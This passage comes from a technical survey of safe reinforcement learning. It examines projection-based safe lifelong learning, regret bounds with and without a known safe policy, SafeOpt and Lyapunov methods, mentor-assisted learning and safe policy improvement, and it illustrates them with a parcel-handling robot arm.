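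Updating the coefficients repairs this. With L fixed, the original equations are linear in sₜ and cₜ, and the cap on the slack limits the length of a vector, so the problem is a second-order cone programme, which is also convex. This update comes last in each round, so every round ends with all known tasks inside their limits if the programme has a solution. It may not have one when L has few basis columns. For example, if L is the single column (1, 0.3), the arm needs a coefficient of at least 1.67 to brake enough but at most 1.54 to respect the force limit.

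Anyone implementing the method from the paper should also check the sign of the cross term in μ₂‖L − L̃‖². Expanding the expression gives a minus, but the paper prints a plus, as do the slides of Bou Ammar and colleagues' talk. The plus would be harmless in the joint problem, since reversing the signs of both L and S leaves every policy unchanged, but it matters in the semidefinite programme. The printed objective there replaces the cross term with an upper bound and increases with the trace of X (the sum of its diagonal entries). The programme therefore returns the X with the smallest trace that the constraints allow, regardless of the proposal L̃. With a minus, the result would depend on the size of L̃ but still not on its direction, so neither version finds the safe point nearest to the proposal.

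### Why the regret grows only with √R

The theorem of Bou Ammar and colleagues sets η = 1/√R. It starts L as a diagonal matrix whose squared entries lie between p and q, and it starts all the coefficients at zero. Then, for every fixed u in K,

Σⱼ [lⱼ(θ̂ⱼ) − lⱼ(u)] = O(√R),

which means that the regret is at most a constant times √R. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as 1/√R. Here u contains a basis and a set of coefficients for every task, so the comparison is with the best fixed collection of policies, one for each task. Bou Ammar and colleagues contrast this with earlier lifelong policy-gradient learners, whose regret grew in proportion to R.

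Two costs determine the step size. Suppose no gradient is longer than G. The constrained solution then moves by at most ηG per round. The learner chooses before it sees the loss, so it is always one step behind, and this costs at most G times ηG per round, or ηG²R in all. The regulariser adds a cost of its own by holding the learner near its starting point. This comes to D/η, where D is the difference in Ω₀ between u and the start. Altogether,

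regret ≤ ηG²R + D/η.

The first term increases with η and the second decreases. Setting η = 1/√R makes both terms proportional to √R, so the bound becomes (G² + D)√R.

*Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (2025) proves a version with explicit constants for lazy projection onto a ball of radius 1, assuming convex losses and gradients of length at most 1. With step size β, the regret over M rounds is at most 1/(2β) + 2βM. For 10,000 rounds, this bound is 250 with a step size of 0.01, 2,005 with 0.1, and 5,002 with 0.0001.

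The safety limits help prove the theorem. Since Aₜαₜ = bₜ − cₜ and the slack is capped, the policy parameters are bounded, and so are the gradients of the loss. For the regret argument, Bou Ammar and colleagues draw on *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári, 2013), which proved a square-root bound for problems with finitely many states and actions.

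The step size η depends on R, which is undefined for a robot that never stops learning. If the step instead shrinks over time, a lazy projection method can have high regret, as *A Unified View of Regularized Dual Averaging and Mirror Descent* (2010) points out. The unconstrained solution may drift so far outside the allowed set that the smaller steps can't bring it back to the other side.

### Gaps between the proof and the robot

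The loss in the theorem does not include the cost of a task. Bou Ammar and colleagues derive it by bounding the logarithm of the expected cost, which moves the costs of the trajectories into a constant that they then drop. The remaining loss rewards a policy for reproducing the recorded actions, so a run in which the arm crushes a parcel counts as much as a smooth delivery. Costs did fall in the experiments, so the software presumably used them, but the theorem applies to the loss as printed. The theorem also evaluates the fixed alternative u on trajectories produced by the learner's own policies, even though u would have moved the arm differently.

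Linearisation causes a second difficulty because the loss is not convex in L and S together. For a convex loss, the tangent never lies above the loss, so a bound on the linearised regret also bounds the true regret. Without convexity, this can fail. Suppose the loss is ½(Ls − 1)² and the learner is at L = 1, s = 0, where the loss is 0.5. At L = 3, s = 1/3, the loss is zero, but the tangent from the learner's point is 0.17. The linearised regret is therefore 0.33, while the true regret is 0.5. Bou Ammar and colleagues concede that linear losses around a single point would be too restrictive, so they choose a new point in every round. This improves the approximation near the current solution but doesn't restore the inequality that the proof needs.

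The bound on how far the constrained solution moves also requires K to be convex. If K is not convex, two nearly identical proposals can have nearest points that are far apart. For example, under the lower bound on L, with one parameter and p = 0.1, the proposals L = 0.01 and L = −0.01 project to 0.32 and −0.32. The proof also assumes an exact projection, while the algorithm alternates between two programmes, one of which is a relaxation. The O(√R) bound therefore holds for an idealised learner with linear losses and a convex region, but has not been proved for the algorithm as implemented.

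Such gaps are easy to overlook. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) reports an error in an earlier proof that a different safe learner has sublinear regret. That proof concerned star-convex sets. Star-convexity is weaker than convexity because it only requires that straight lines from one particular point to all the others stay inside the set.

The constant in front of √R can be very large, even for the idealised learner. It contains the total number of tasks as a factor, so the theorem is useful when a limited set of tasks recurs. If every round brought a new task, the bound would grow faster than R and guarantee nothing. For small p, the constant also grows roughly as 1/p⁴, so lowering p from 1 to 0.1 could multiply it by up to 10,000. In the experiments, values of p and q between 0.1 and 10 gave similar average costs, which suggests the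 bound is far from tight.

A later paper, *Provably Efficient Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Representation*, proves a regret bound of order √K over K episodes for any sequence of tasks, and the bound does not depend on the number of tasks. It assumes that the tasks share the same dynamics, so it would cover a change in the parcel's destination but not in its weight.

### Obedience in three simulators

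Bou Ammar and colleagues tested their learner in simulation on a mass on a damped spring, a cart that balances a pole, and a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. Other researchers had already used the quadrotor model to control real machines. The team made ten tasks from each system by changing physical properties, such as the quadrotor's inertia about its three axes. In each round the learner received 50 trajectories of 150 steps from one task. The number of rounds ranged from 150 for the spring to 10,000 for the quadrotor.

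Bou Ammar and colleagues compared their learner with a standard policy-gradient method, which learned without a shared basis and received 50 extra trajectories per iteration, and with PG-ELLA, a lifelong learner from 2014 that shares a basis between tasks but has no safety limits. On tasks without limits, the new learner started with lower costs and learned faster than both. It also did better when alternating more often between L and S within a round. They published no cost curves for tasks with limits, so the experiments do not show how much the limits reduce performance.

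To test the limits, they gave the learner the same task in every round and tracked its parameters. The new learner kept to the allowed region, while the other methods could stray outside it. Bou Ammar and colleagues also counted how many times each method had to observe a task before its parameters met the limits:

| System | New learner | PG-ELLA | Standard policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 1 | 95 | 100 |
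| Cart and pole | 1 | 309 | 320 |
| Quadrotor | 1 | 510 | 545 |

If each observation consisted of the usual 50 trajectories, PG-ELLA flew the quadrotor 25,500 times before its parameters entered the region. The new learner's better score follows from its design, because it projects its parameters into the region after the first observation and keeps them there. The other two methods had no information about the limits, so their parameters entered the region only because ordinary learning happened to lead them there. The result does confirm that the alternating programmes found points within the limits on these systems, which the theory alone does not ensure.

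A score of 1 also doesn't protect the first observation. The projection covers only tasks that the learner has already met, so the learner runs the first 50 trajectories on a new task before the projection applies. Those trajectories are safe only if the initial policy is. The theorem starts with all coefficients at zero, which sets every policy parameter to zero. That policy meets the limits only when no entry of bₜ is negative. The parcel arm must have a braking gain of at least 0.5, so it would start outside its safe region.

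Bou Ammar and colleagues specified the regions beforehand as limits on the policy parameters, and they put the word "safe" in quotation marks. They measured whether the parameters stayed within those limits, but did not report whether policies inside the region caused crashes or excessive forces. A learner could pass the same test even if policies in the region crashed the quadrotor. The experiments therefore support the claim that projection enforces a given region, but whether that region is safe depends on how it was specified.

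Guarantees about behaviour itself are harder to obtain. In *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Schiffer and Janson (2025) require the system's state to stay within a safe range with high probability while the learner is still finding out how the system responds to its actions. For a linear system whose state is a single number, they prove regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and describe their algorithm as the first safe one to achieve this rate. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) proves a similar rate for larger problems with a linear structure. In some episodes, its learner runs a policy already known to be safe, and the number of such episodes grows only logarithmically with the total.

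## Must a safe policy be known in advance?

Projection needs a safe region specified in advance. Other methods meant to guarantee safety during learning need a different kind of prior knowledge, and two arguments show why none of them can work without any.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call an update rule safe if it keeps some measure of failure, such as the error rate on an earlier task, within a limit δ for every new dataset D′ that it might receive:

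E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ for all D′.

Here M(θ, D′) is the rule's change to the parameters, φ measures the failure, and the average runs over inputs x and correct outputs y from the earlier task. The dataset D′ can be empty. A rule that learns only from data then changes nothing, so the condition becomes E[φ(θ, x, y)] ≤ δ, which means the policy must be safe before the first update.

The definition allows θ to change even when the dataset is empty. For example, a rule could respond to any input by replacing θ with a safe policy stored in its memory. But someone would have had to find that policy first, so the rule would still depend on a safe policy known in advance. The definition also sets no requirement for the new task, so a rule that never changes θ satisfies it whenever the starting policy is safe.

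The second argument concerns a learner's first action. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell them apart. Any rule the agent follows gives one of the actions a probability of at least one half. If that action is the bad one, the agent gets low reward forever at least half the time. The agent could avoid the choice by doing nothing, but only if it knew that doing nothing was harmless, and a robot arm that switches off its motors, for example, may drop its parcel.

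### The forms that safety knowledge takes

Safe learning methods differ in what they ask engineers to supply.

| Form of knowledge | What someone has to supply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on parameters | Inequalities that only safe policies satisfy | Nobody knows how to write them for most neural networks |
| Labels for unsafe actions | The forbidden actions in every state | The labels have to look far enough ahead |
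| Model of the dynamics | A prediction of the next state, with a bound on its error | The bound may be wrong |
| Demonstrations | Safe actions in a range of states | They leave other states and actions open |
| Safe starting policy | One policy whose expected cost is below the limit | It gives no information about other policies |

Labels may seem the easiest of these to provide. Anisimov and colleagues point out that engineers can often list forbidden actions, such as moving towards an adjacent hole on a frozen lake, without a full model of the environment. Their method labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step, and uses the labels to certify a region of network weights.

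Looking one step ahead is enough on a grid, but often not for a machine with momentum. If the parcel arm is moving at full speed a centimetre above the belt, there may be no torque that can stop it in time, in which case every action in that state is unsafe. Anisimov and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every state with an unsafe action also has a safe one. To meet this assumption for the arm, the engineers would have to forbid the earlier torques that caused the excessive speed. That requires knowing how quickly the arm can brake, so the labels would contain part of a dynamics model.

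Engineers can sometimes derive a safe policy from other knowledge. If they know a safe action in every state, they can build a policy that chooses those actions, although they still have to train a neural network to do the same. Anisimov and colleagues' algorithm checks the trained network and stops if the network fails the check. A dynamics model can also yield a safe policy, at least near the states where the model is accurate. It is harder to derive other knowledge from a safe policy. Engineers who know only that gains of (1.4, 0.6) are safe cannot infer whether gains of (1.5, 0.6) are. A known policy can also set a minimum level of performance, but that is a different requirement from a limit on cost.

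### What a known safe policy buys

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves what a learner can achieve with and without a known safe policy. The learner has K episodes of H steps each in an environment with S states and A actions, and it doesn't know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. A policy is strictly safe if its expected cost c₀ is below the limit d.

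In the first case, the learner knows a strictly safe policy and its cost. It estimates the cost of each action from experience and adds an allowance for uncertainty, which shrinks as it tries the action more often. At first it runs only the known policy. Once the cautious estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and d, the learner considers every policy whose cautious cost estimate is at most d. Among these it runs the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. With a probability as close to one as the engineers choose, every policy it runs has an expected cost within d. Its regret, measured in lost reward against the best safe policy, is of order

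(H³ / (d − c₀)) √(S³AK),

up to logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with √K. This is zero violation in expectation, so a single unlucky episode can still cost more than d.

In the second case, the learner knows that a strictly safe policy exists and knows its cost c₀, but not which policy it is. The regret has the same order. The total violation is no longer always zero, but it stays below a constant regardless of the number of episodes. To compute this total, Liu and colleagues sum the expected cost minus d over all episodes and count a negative sum as zero, so an episode with a low cost can offset one with a high cost.

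Liu and colleagues write only that zero violation "may not" be achievable in the second case, but a small example shows that it cannot always be achieved. Suppose each episode is a single choice between two actions, one with a cost of 1 and the other with a cost of 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.25. The learner knows that a policy with zero cost exists, but not which action is the costly one. To be sure of staying within the limit in the first episode, it would have to give each action a probability of at most 0.25, which is impossible because the two probabilities must sum to 1.

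The constants in these theorems are large. With 10 steps, 10 states, 2 actions and a gap of 1 between c₀ and d, the factor H⁴S³A/(d − c₀)² is 20 million. Ignoring logarithms and smaller constants, the theorems allow the first learner to repeat its known policy for that many episodes before it tries anything else, and the second to violate the limit in about as many. These are upper bounds, and a learner may do far better in practice, but a guarantee of bounded violation does not ensure that accidents will be few.

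A later paper, *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024), also assumes a known strictly safe policy and guarantees zero violation in every episode with high probability. Its regret bound is of order (H^2.5 / (d − c₀)) √(S²AK), which is 10 times lower than Liu and colleagues' bound in the small example. When the gap d − c₀ is a fixed fraction of H, the bound has the best possible dependence on H. But the paper's allowance for uncertainty contains the term 10⁴H²S² divided by roughly the number of times the learner has tried an action. In the small example, this term alone exceeds 1, the highest possible cost of a step, until the learner has tried the action 100 million times. With the formula as written, the learner would therefore run little besides the baseline policy for a very long time.

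Both bounds depend on the gap d − c₀. If the known policy is only just safe, so that the gap is 0.1 rather than 1, the leading term of the regret is ten times larger. Some such dependence is unavoidable for learners whose total violation grows more slowly than the square root of time. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) proves a lower bound on their regret that depends on how far the safe solution lies below the limit. A safe policy well below the limit is therefore more useful than one just below it, even if both are acceptable to run.

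### Growing a safe set from a seed

A learner that knows one safe policy still has to find out which others are safe. It can do this without risk if small changes in the policy have limited effects on safety. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) developed SafeOpt, an algorithm based on this principle. One of their applications was choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, where even trying a painful pattern is unacceptable.

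Let f(x) be the unknown quality of a choice x, which is safe if f(x) ≥ h. The engineers supply a seed, at least one choice known to be safe, and a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast f can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L |x − x′|.

If the learner has measured f(x), then any x′ with f(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h must also be safe. The learner can try x′, measure f there, and extend the safe set again.

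Suppose the parcel arm has a single gain x between 0 and 10. Let f(x) be its safety margin, the force a parcel can bear minus the greatest force the arm applies, so that h = 0. The true margin, which the learner doesn't know, is

f(x) = 2 − |x − 2| for x ≤ 5, and f(x) = 3 − |x − 9| for x > 5.

Gains from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10 are safe. Between 4 and 6, the arm crushes parcels, perhaps because it vibrates. The best gain is 9, with a margin of 3.

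The learner starts from the seed x = 1 and is given L = 1. It measures a margin of 1, which certifies every gain from 0 to 2. At x = 2 it measures a margin of 2, which certifies every gain up to 4. At x = 4 the margin is 0, so the expansion stops. The learner settles on x = 2 and never tries x = 9.

More measurements between 0 and 4 would not help. A second arm could have the same margins as the first up to x = 4 but a margin of 4 − x from there on, so that every higher gain is unsafe. This arm also respects L = 1. A learner that jumped to 9 with the first arm would do the same with the second, because its measurements would be identical, and would exceed the force limit by 5. Sui and colleagues therefore compare their algorithm with the best choice it can reach safely from the seed rather than the best choice overall.

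Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a confidence interval for f at every point. It uses the lower ends of these intervals to certify new points as safe. It then samples the most uncertain point among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. With high probability, every sample is safe, and after a finite number of samples the algorithm finds a choice within ε of the best one reachable. If the learner can measure the arm's margin only to within 0.1, the reachable gains shrink to the range from 0.1 to 3.9.

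The guarantee depends on L. If the engineers overestimate it as 2, the learner remains safe but approaches x = 4 in steps that each cover half the remaining distance. If they underestimate it as 0.5, the measurement at x = 2 seems to certify gains up to 6, including 5, where the arm crushes parcels. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) found that a low value also led a related algorithm to keep sampling points that were unlikely to expand the safe set. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some variants of SafeOpt do without L and certify points directly from the statistical model. They then rely on that model's assumptions about how smooth f is.

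A better seed can help even when improving the algorithm would not. If the engineers also know that x = 8 is safe, one measurement there gives a margin of 2 and certifies the range from 6 to 10. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids the problem of separate safe regions by requiring a larger and more informative seed set. For linear constraints, the number of seed points it needs grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

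### Safe states as a seed

SafeOpt treats each trial as a single choice and ignores what happens within it. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to a system whose state changes from step to step. The method starts with a policy and a small set of states from which that policy reliably returns the system to a target.

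They use a Lyapunov function v to decide whether other states are safe. It gives each state a height, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Energy is often a suitable choice of v for a physical system. If a policy lowers v at every step from all states of height up to c, a run that starts among these states never leaves them and eventually reaches the target. Control engineers call this set of states a region of attraction.

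The learner has a rough model of the dynamics and a statistical estimate of the model's error. It checks whether v decreases at each state on a grid, even in the worst case the estimate allows, with an extra margin to cover the states between grid points. It then chooses the policy for which this check certifies the largest region, collects data inside that region to improve the model, and repeats. In a simulation, the learner trained a neural network to balance an inverted pendulum without letting it fall.

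This method explores more efficiently than blind trial and error, but it requires more prior knowledge than SafeOpt does. Engineers must supply the rough model, limits on how fast the dynamics and the policy can change, a Lyapunov function and the initial policy. The grid also becomes impractical in high dimensions, since four state variables with 100 values each give 100 million grid points. Newer methods need less computation but still depend on starting assumptions. For example, the controller in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) begins with a safe seed and uses a Lipschitz bound.

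### When the seed stops being safe

Both algorithms can keep enlarging their safe sets because the function they learn about stays the same, but in continual learning that function may change. Suppose heavier parcels reduce the arm's margin by 1.5 at every gain. The seed x = 1 now has a margin of −0.5, so a learner that returned to it as a precaution would crush a parcel. In the lower interval, only gains from 1.5 to 2.5 remain safe.

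SafeOpt cannot withdraw a certificate. It intersects each new confidence interval with all earlier ones, so its lower estimate of the margin at any point can never fall. At x = 3, light parcels might have given an interval from 0.9 to 1.1, while heavy ones give −0.6 to −0.4. These intervals don't overlap, and the theory doesn't cover what the algorithm should do next. Berkenkamp and colleagues intersect their intervals in the same way, and state that they do this to ensure that safe states and actions cannot become unsafe.

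Engineers could allow for change by keeping a reserve. If they knew that no future parcel would lower the margin by more than 1.5, they could restrict the arm to gains from 1.5 to 2.5 from the start. But they would also need to know a bound on the change, and if the margin could fall by more than 2, no gain in the lower interval would be usable.

A formal proof of safety does not prevent this either. In one of Anisimov and colleagues' experiments, an agent collects apples on a grid and has to avoid poisoned ones. A policy with a perfect safety record in the original layout finished every run in a new layout, but scored −0.04 on average, compared with 0.96 for policies that had adapted. Collecting a poisoned apple loses the agent exactly 1 point, so the old policy probably collected one more per run than the adapted policies did. Anisimov and colleagues guarantee that a policy stays safe in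 the original layout while it learns the new one, but they do not guarantee that it is safe in the new one.

### Simulators, supervisors and tolerated accidents

Engineers who lack a safe policy can look for one in a simulator, where a fatal error does no harm. The resulting policy's safety depends on the simulator's accuracy, so someone still has to know how much the simulator can differ from reality. Plaut and colleagues also argue that agents with a wide range of tasks will eventually meet situations that their laboratory training did not prepare them for.

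A human supervisor can show the agent how to act safely when it needs help. In Plaut and colleagues' 2025 model, the agent may ask a mentor at any step what they would do. It asks when its situation is too different from those it has seen, and otherwise relies on what the mentor showed it in similar situations. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of questions both approach zero over time, even when some errors are irreversible and nobody resets the agent.

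Progress can be very slow. The bound on total regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps, where n is the number of dimensions of the state space. Ignoring constants, after a million steps the bound on average regret per step has fallen to 10% of its initial value with two dimensions, but only to 53% with ten. The agent also needs to know in advance a class of policies that contains the mentor's. Regret is measured against the mentor's performance, including the mentor's mistakes.

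Without a restriction on the mentor's policy, supervision cannot be phased out safely. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in the worst case an agent either keeps asking the mentor for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They measure success by the probability of avoiding catastrophe at every step. Small risks accumulate over steps just as they do over updates, so the total risk must become small, not just the average risk per step. Their algorithm achieves this when the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn.

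The remaining option is to accept some violations. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) presents an algorithm whose guarantee does not let safe episodes offset unsafe ones. The share of episodes that exceed the limit by any fixed amount shrinks to zero, although their number may keep growing. The method cannot make every episode safe, so it suits only soft constraints.

Tolerated violations are also harder to limit when the environment keeps changing. Liu and colleagues bound the total violation by a constant in one fixed environment, where their learner incurs the violations in the early episodes, while its estimates are poor. If each new kind of parcel makes the old estimates useless, the learner has to start again, and the guarantee allows the same total violation again each time.

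## Can safety mean doing no worse than the present policy?

Engineers who cannot describe a safe region usually do have a policy in service, and they can require every new policy to perform about as well. The policy in service is then the baseline, π_b, and the constraint on a new policy π is

J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ε,

where ε is the loss in expected return that the engineers will tolerate. Nobody can compute either return exactly for a real machine, so learners estimate them from data and aim for a high-probability version:

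Pr[J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the risk that misleading data cause the learner to choose a policy below the floor.

The baseline always meets this constraint, so at least one policy is always permitted. But the learner does not know the boundary of the set of permitted policies, so it cannot project onto that set. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) raise this objection to the projection method of Bou Ammar and colleagues in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*. A learner with only a baseline has to estimate from the baseline's data how well a different policy would do.

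### Why small changes are easier to trust

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the result behind most of these methods, the performance difference lemma. It uses the advantage A_b(s, a), which is the amount the agent gains on average by taking action a in state s and then following the baseline, compared with following the baseline from the start. The lemma states that

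J(π) − J(π_b) = E_π[Σₜ γᵗ A_b(sₜ, aₜ)],

where the average runs over episodes of the new policy.

To prove this, let V_b(s) be the baseline's expected return from state s. The advantage of the action at step t is the expected value of rₜ + γV_b(sₜ₊₁) − V_b(sₜ). When we discount these terms and add them up along an episode, every V_b cancels except the first, which leaves the total discounted reward minus V_b(s₀). The average of this is J(π) − J(π_b).

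A policy that chooses actions with non-negative advantages in every state therefore cannot be worse than the baseline. However, the average is over the states the new policy visits, while the data come from the baseline. A parcel arm that pushes a little harder may look better in every recorded state and still reach speeds that the baseline never reached.

Kakade and Langford's remedy is to change the policy gradually. At each step the new policy follows a candidate π′ with probability α and the baseline otherwise:

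π = (1 − α)π_b + απ′.

The first t decisions all come from the baseline with probability (1 − α)ᵗ, and as long as they do, the states have the same distribution as in the data. The benefit of the candidate's better choices is proportional to α. Harm from unfamiliar states requires an earlier departure from the baseline as well as a present one, so for small α it is proportional to α². If we multiply returns and advantages by 1 − γ, so that returns lie between 0 and the highest reward R, the theorem reads

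J(π) − J(π_b) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [Ā − 2αγm / (1 − γ(1 − α))].

Ā is the candidate's average advantage across the states the baseline visits, and m is the largest absolute value of its average advantage in any one state.

Suppose γ = 0.9, R = 1, Ā = 0.1 and m = 1. For a complete switch to the candidate (α = 1), the bound is −17, which is useless because the return cannot fall by more than 1. For α = 0.0025, the bound is a gain of 0.0014, so the learner is sure to improve if it follows the candidate in one of every 400 decisions. *Safe Policy Iteration* gives the same reason for small updates: data from one policy are a good guide to another when the two visit similar states.

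Kakade and Langford assume that the learner can restart in states drawn from a distribution of its choosing, and they guarantee that each update improves the average return from those states. They concede that an update cannot in general also improve the return from the states where the agent really starts, so a robot arm could improve on average from its practice positions while getting worse at its job. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), neither this algorithm nor its successor has a version that keeps the guarantee of improvement at each step when it uses function approximation, such as a neural network.

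### Testing a policy before running it

The obvious way to check a candidate is to run it and average the returns. For n returns between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average exceeds the true mean by t or more to e^(−2nt²). To get within 0.05 with 95% confidence on one side, the engineers need

n = ln 20 / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 600 episodes.

Getting within 0.01 takes about 15,000 episodes. Each one runs an unproven policy, so a bad candidate would crush parcels during the test meant to detect it.

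Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, test candidates on recordings of earlier policies instead. The user chooses a floor on the return and a risk δ, and the algorithm then proceeds in four steps:

1. It sets aside a fifth of the recorded episodes for the search and keeps the rest for the test.
2. On the search data, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted return among those it expects to pass the test.
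3. On the test data, it computes a lower confidence bound on that policy's return.
4. If the bound reaches the floor, it returns the new policy. Otherwise it reports "no solution found", and the old policy stays in service.

Splitting the data prevents the common statistical error of testing several policies on the same episodes and accepting any that pass. With only two policies, the risk of accepting a bad one could reach 2δ, and a search may compare thousands.

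The algorithm uses importance sampling to evaluate a new policy from recordings of the old one. It multiplies each recorded return by the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the old one. The average is then correct in expectation, provided the old policy sometimes takes every action the new one might. But these weights can be very large. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each of ten recorded actions, the episode's return is multiplied by 1,024. With Hoeffding's inequality, returns would then have to be treated as ranging from 0 to 1,024. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of that range, so it would rise from 600 to about 630 million. Thomas and colleagues use a different inequality that caps the largest values. A cap can only lower the estimate, so the lower bound remains valid.

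On Mountain Car, a standard simulated control problem, this method produced its first safe improvement from 900 episodes, or from 400 with a precaution against overfitting. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, needed as few as 50. The bootstrap can exceed the stated risk for some distributions, so Thomas and colleagues call the resulting algorithm only "semi-safe". In their experiments, though, the share of policies wrongly declared safe with every type of bound stayed below 0.6% on Mountain Car and was zero on a grid and on a digital marketing problem, against an allowed 5%. These error rates come from a variant that reuses test data after the policy has changed, so the strict guarantee covers it only up to the first change. Kakade and Langford's algorithm, also tested on the grid, did not change the policy within the experiment's roughly 1,400 episodes.

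The risk δ applies to each update and adds up across updates, as in Mestres and colleagues' method. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the original paper's bound on the risk of accepting at least one bad policy in k updates from 2δ to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 updates and so guarantees nothing. Keeping the total risk to 5% over those 20 updates would double the number of episodes that Hoeffding's inequality requires for each update, from 600 to 1,200.

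### Copying the baseline where data are few

Importance sampling works poorly for long episodes because the weights multiply at every step. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, avoid it for problems with finitely many states and actions. Their algorithm, SPIBB, builds a model of the environment from a fixed set of baseline recordings and marks every state-action pair that the baseline tried fewer than N times. In each state, the new policy keeps the baseline's probabilities for the marked actions and gives the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value. The algorithm then recomputes the values and repeats the policy update until the policy stops changing.

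Suppose the parcel arm's baseline, in one position, chooses a weak, medium or strong torque with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The recordings contain 50 weak, 40 medium and 2 strong choices, and both strong ones happened to go well. An ordinary learner would rate strong torque best and always use it. With N = 10, SPIBB leaves the probability of strong torque at 0.1 and gives the other 0.9 to the better of weak and medium.

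A variant allows the new policy to use a rarely tried action less often than the baseline did, but never more often. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes the variant as removing all probability from such an action if its estimated value is poor. Laroche and colleagues could not prove a safety guarantee for the variant, but it was safer and performed better than the original in most of their experiments.

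The theorem for the original algorithm limits the loss relative to the baseline to

4V/(1 − γ) × √[(2/N) ln(2SA·2ˢ/δ)],

minus the improvement that the model predicts. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and V is the highest possible return. One of the experiments used a grid with 25 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. With V = 1, N = 10 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 180, although no policy on that grid can lose more than 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 33 million tries of each action in each state. The theorem explains why copying the baseline helps, but it certifies nothing at realistic values of N.

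The experimental evidence is much stronger. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets on the grid, where the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced catastrophic policies, even from large datasets, because the baseline had tried some actions only once or twice. The variant of SPIBB scored above the baseline even when averaged over only its worst 1% of runs.

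They also tested a neural network that steered a simulated helicopter. Standard deep Q-learning produced policies that were worse than the baseline on average. The SPIBB version beat the baseline on average and, with N of at least 8, also in the worst tenth of the 300 runs. A helicopter almost never returns to exactly the same state, so they replaced the counts with a heuristic measure of how close the recorded states were. The theorem does not cover this measure.

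### Spending a performance budget

A learner confined to recordings can't find out what an untried action would do. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, allow it to explore as long as its total performance keeps up with the baseline's. After every episode k, the policies run so far must satisfy

J(π₁) + … + J(πₖ) ≥ (1 − α) k J(π_b).

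If the baseline earns a reward of 1 per episode and α is 0.1, each baseline episode adds 0.1 to the margin above the required total reward. After nine such episodes, the learner can earn nothing in one episode and still meet the constraint.

The learner first computes confidence intervals for the rewards and the transition probabilities. It finds the policy that would be best if the environment were as favourable as the intervals allow, then computes that policy's worst-case performance within the same intervals. If the budget covers this worst case, the learner runs the policy, and otherwise it runs the baseline. Data from both policies narrow the intervals. With high probability the learner never breaks the constraint, and the paper's regret bounds show that it still learns.

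The budget is harder to manage when nobody resets the arm. If an exploratory torque jams it, the baseline may earn no reward from there, so running the baseline does not refill the budget. Garcelon and colleagues handle this case by assuming that every policy can get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time. That assumption excludes irreversible accidents, because a permanently damaged arm cannot return to its undamaged state.

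Even with resets, a budget lets a policy offset future harm with past success. After 900 good deliveries, the arm in the example may deliver nothing for a hundred episodes. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) prevents this by keeping performance close to the baseline at every step of every episode. Under the paper's assumptions about the environment, this stricter rule increases regret only by a constant factor. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) extends conservative exploration to continuous problems without a model of the environment, using importance sampling to check the constraint. It also adapts the idea to deep reinforcement learning, where the evidence is experimental.

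### Forecasting under changing conditions

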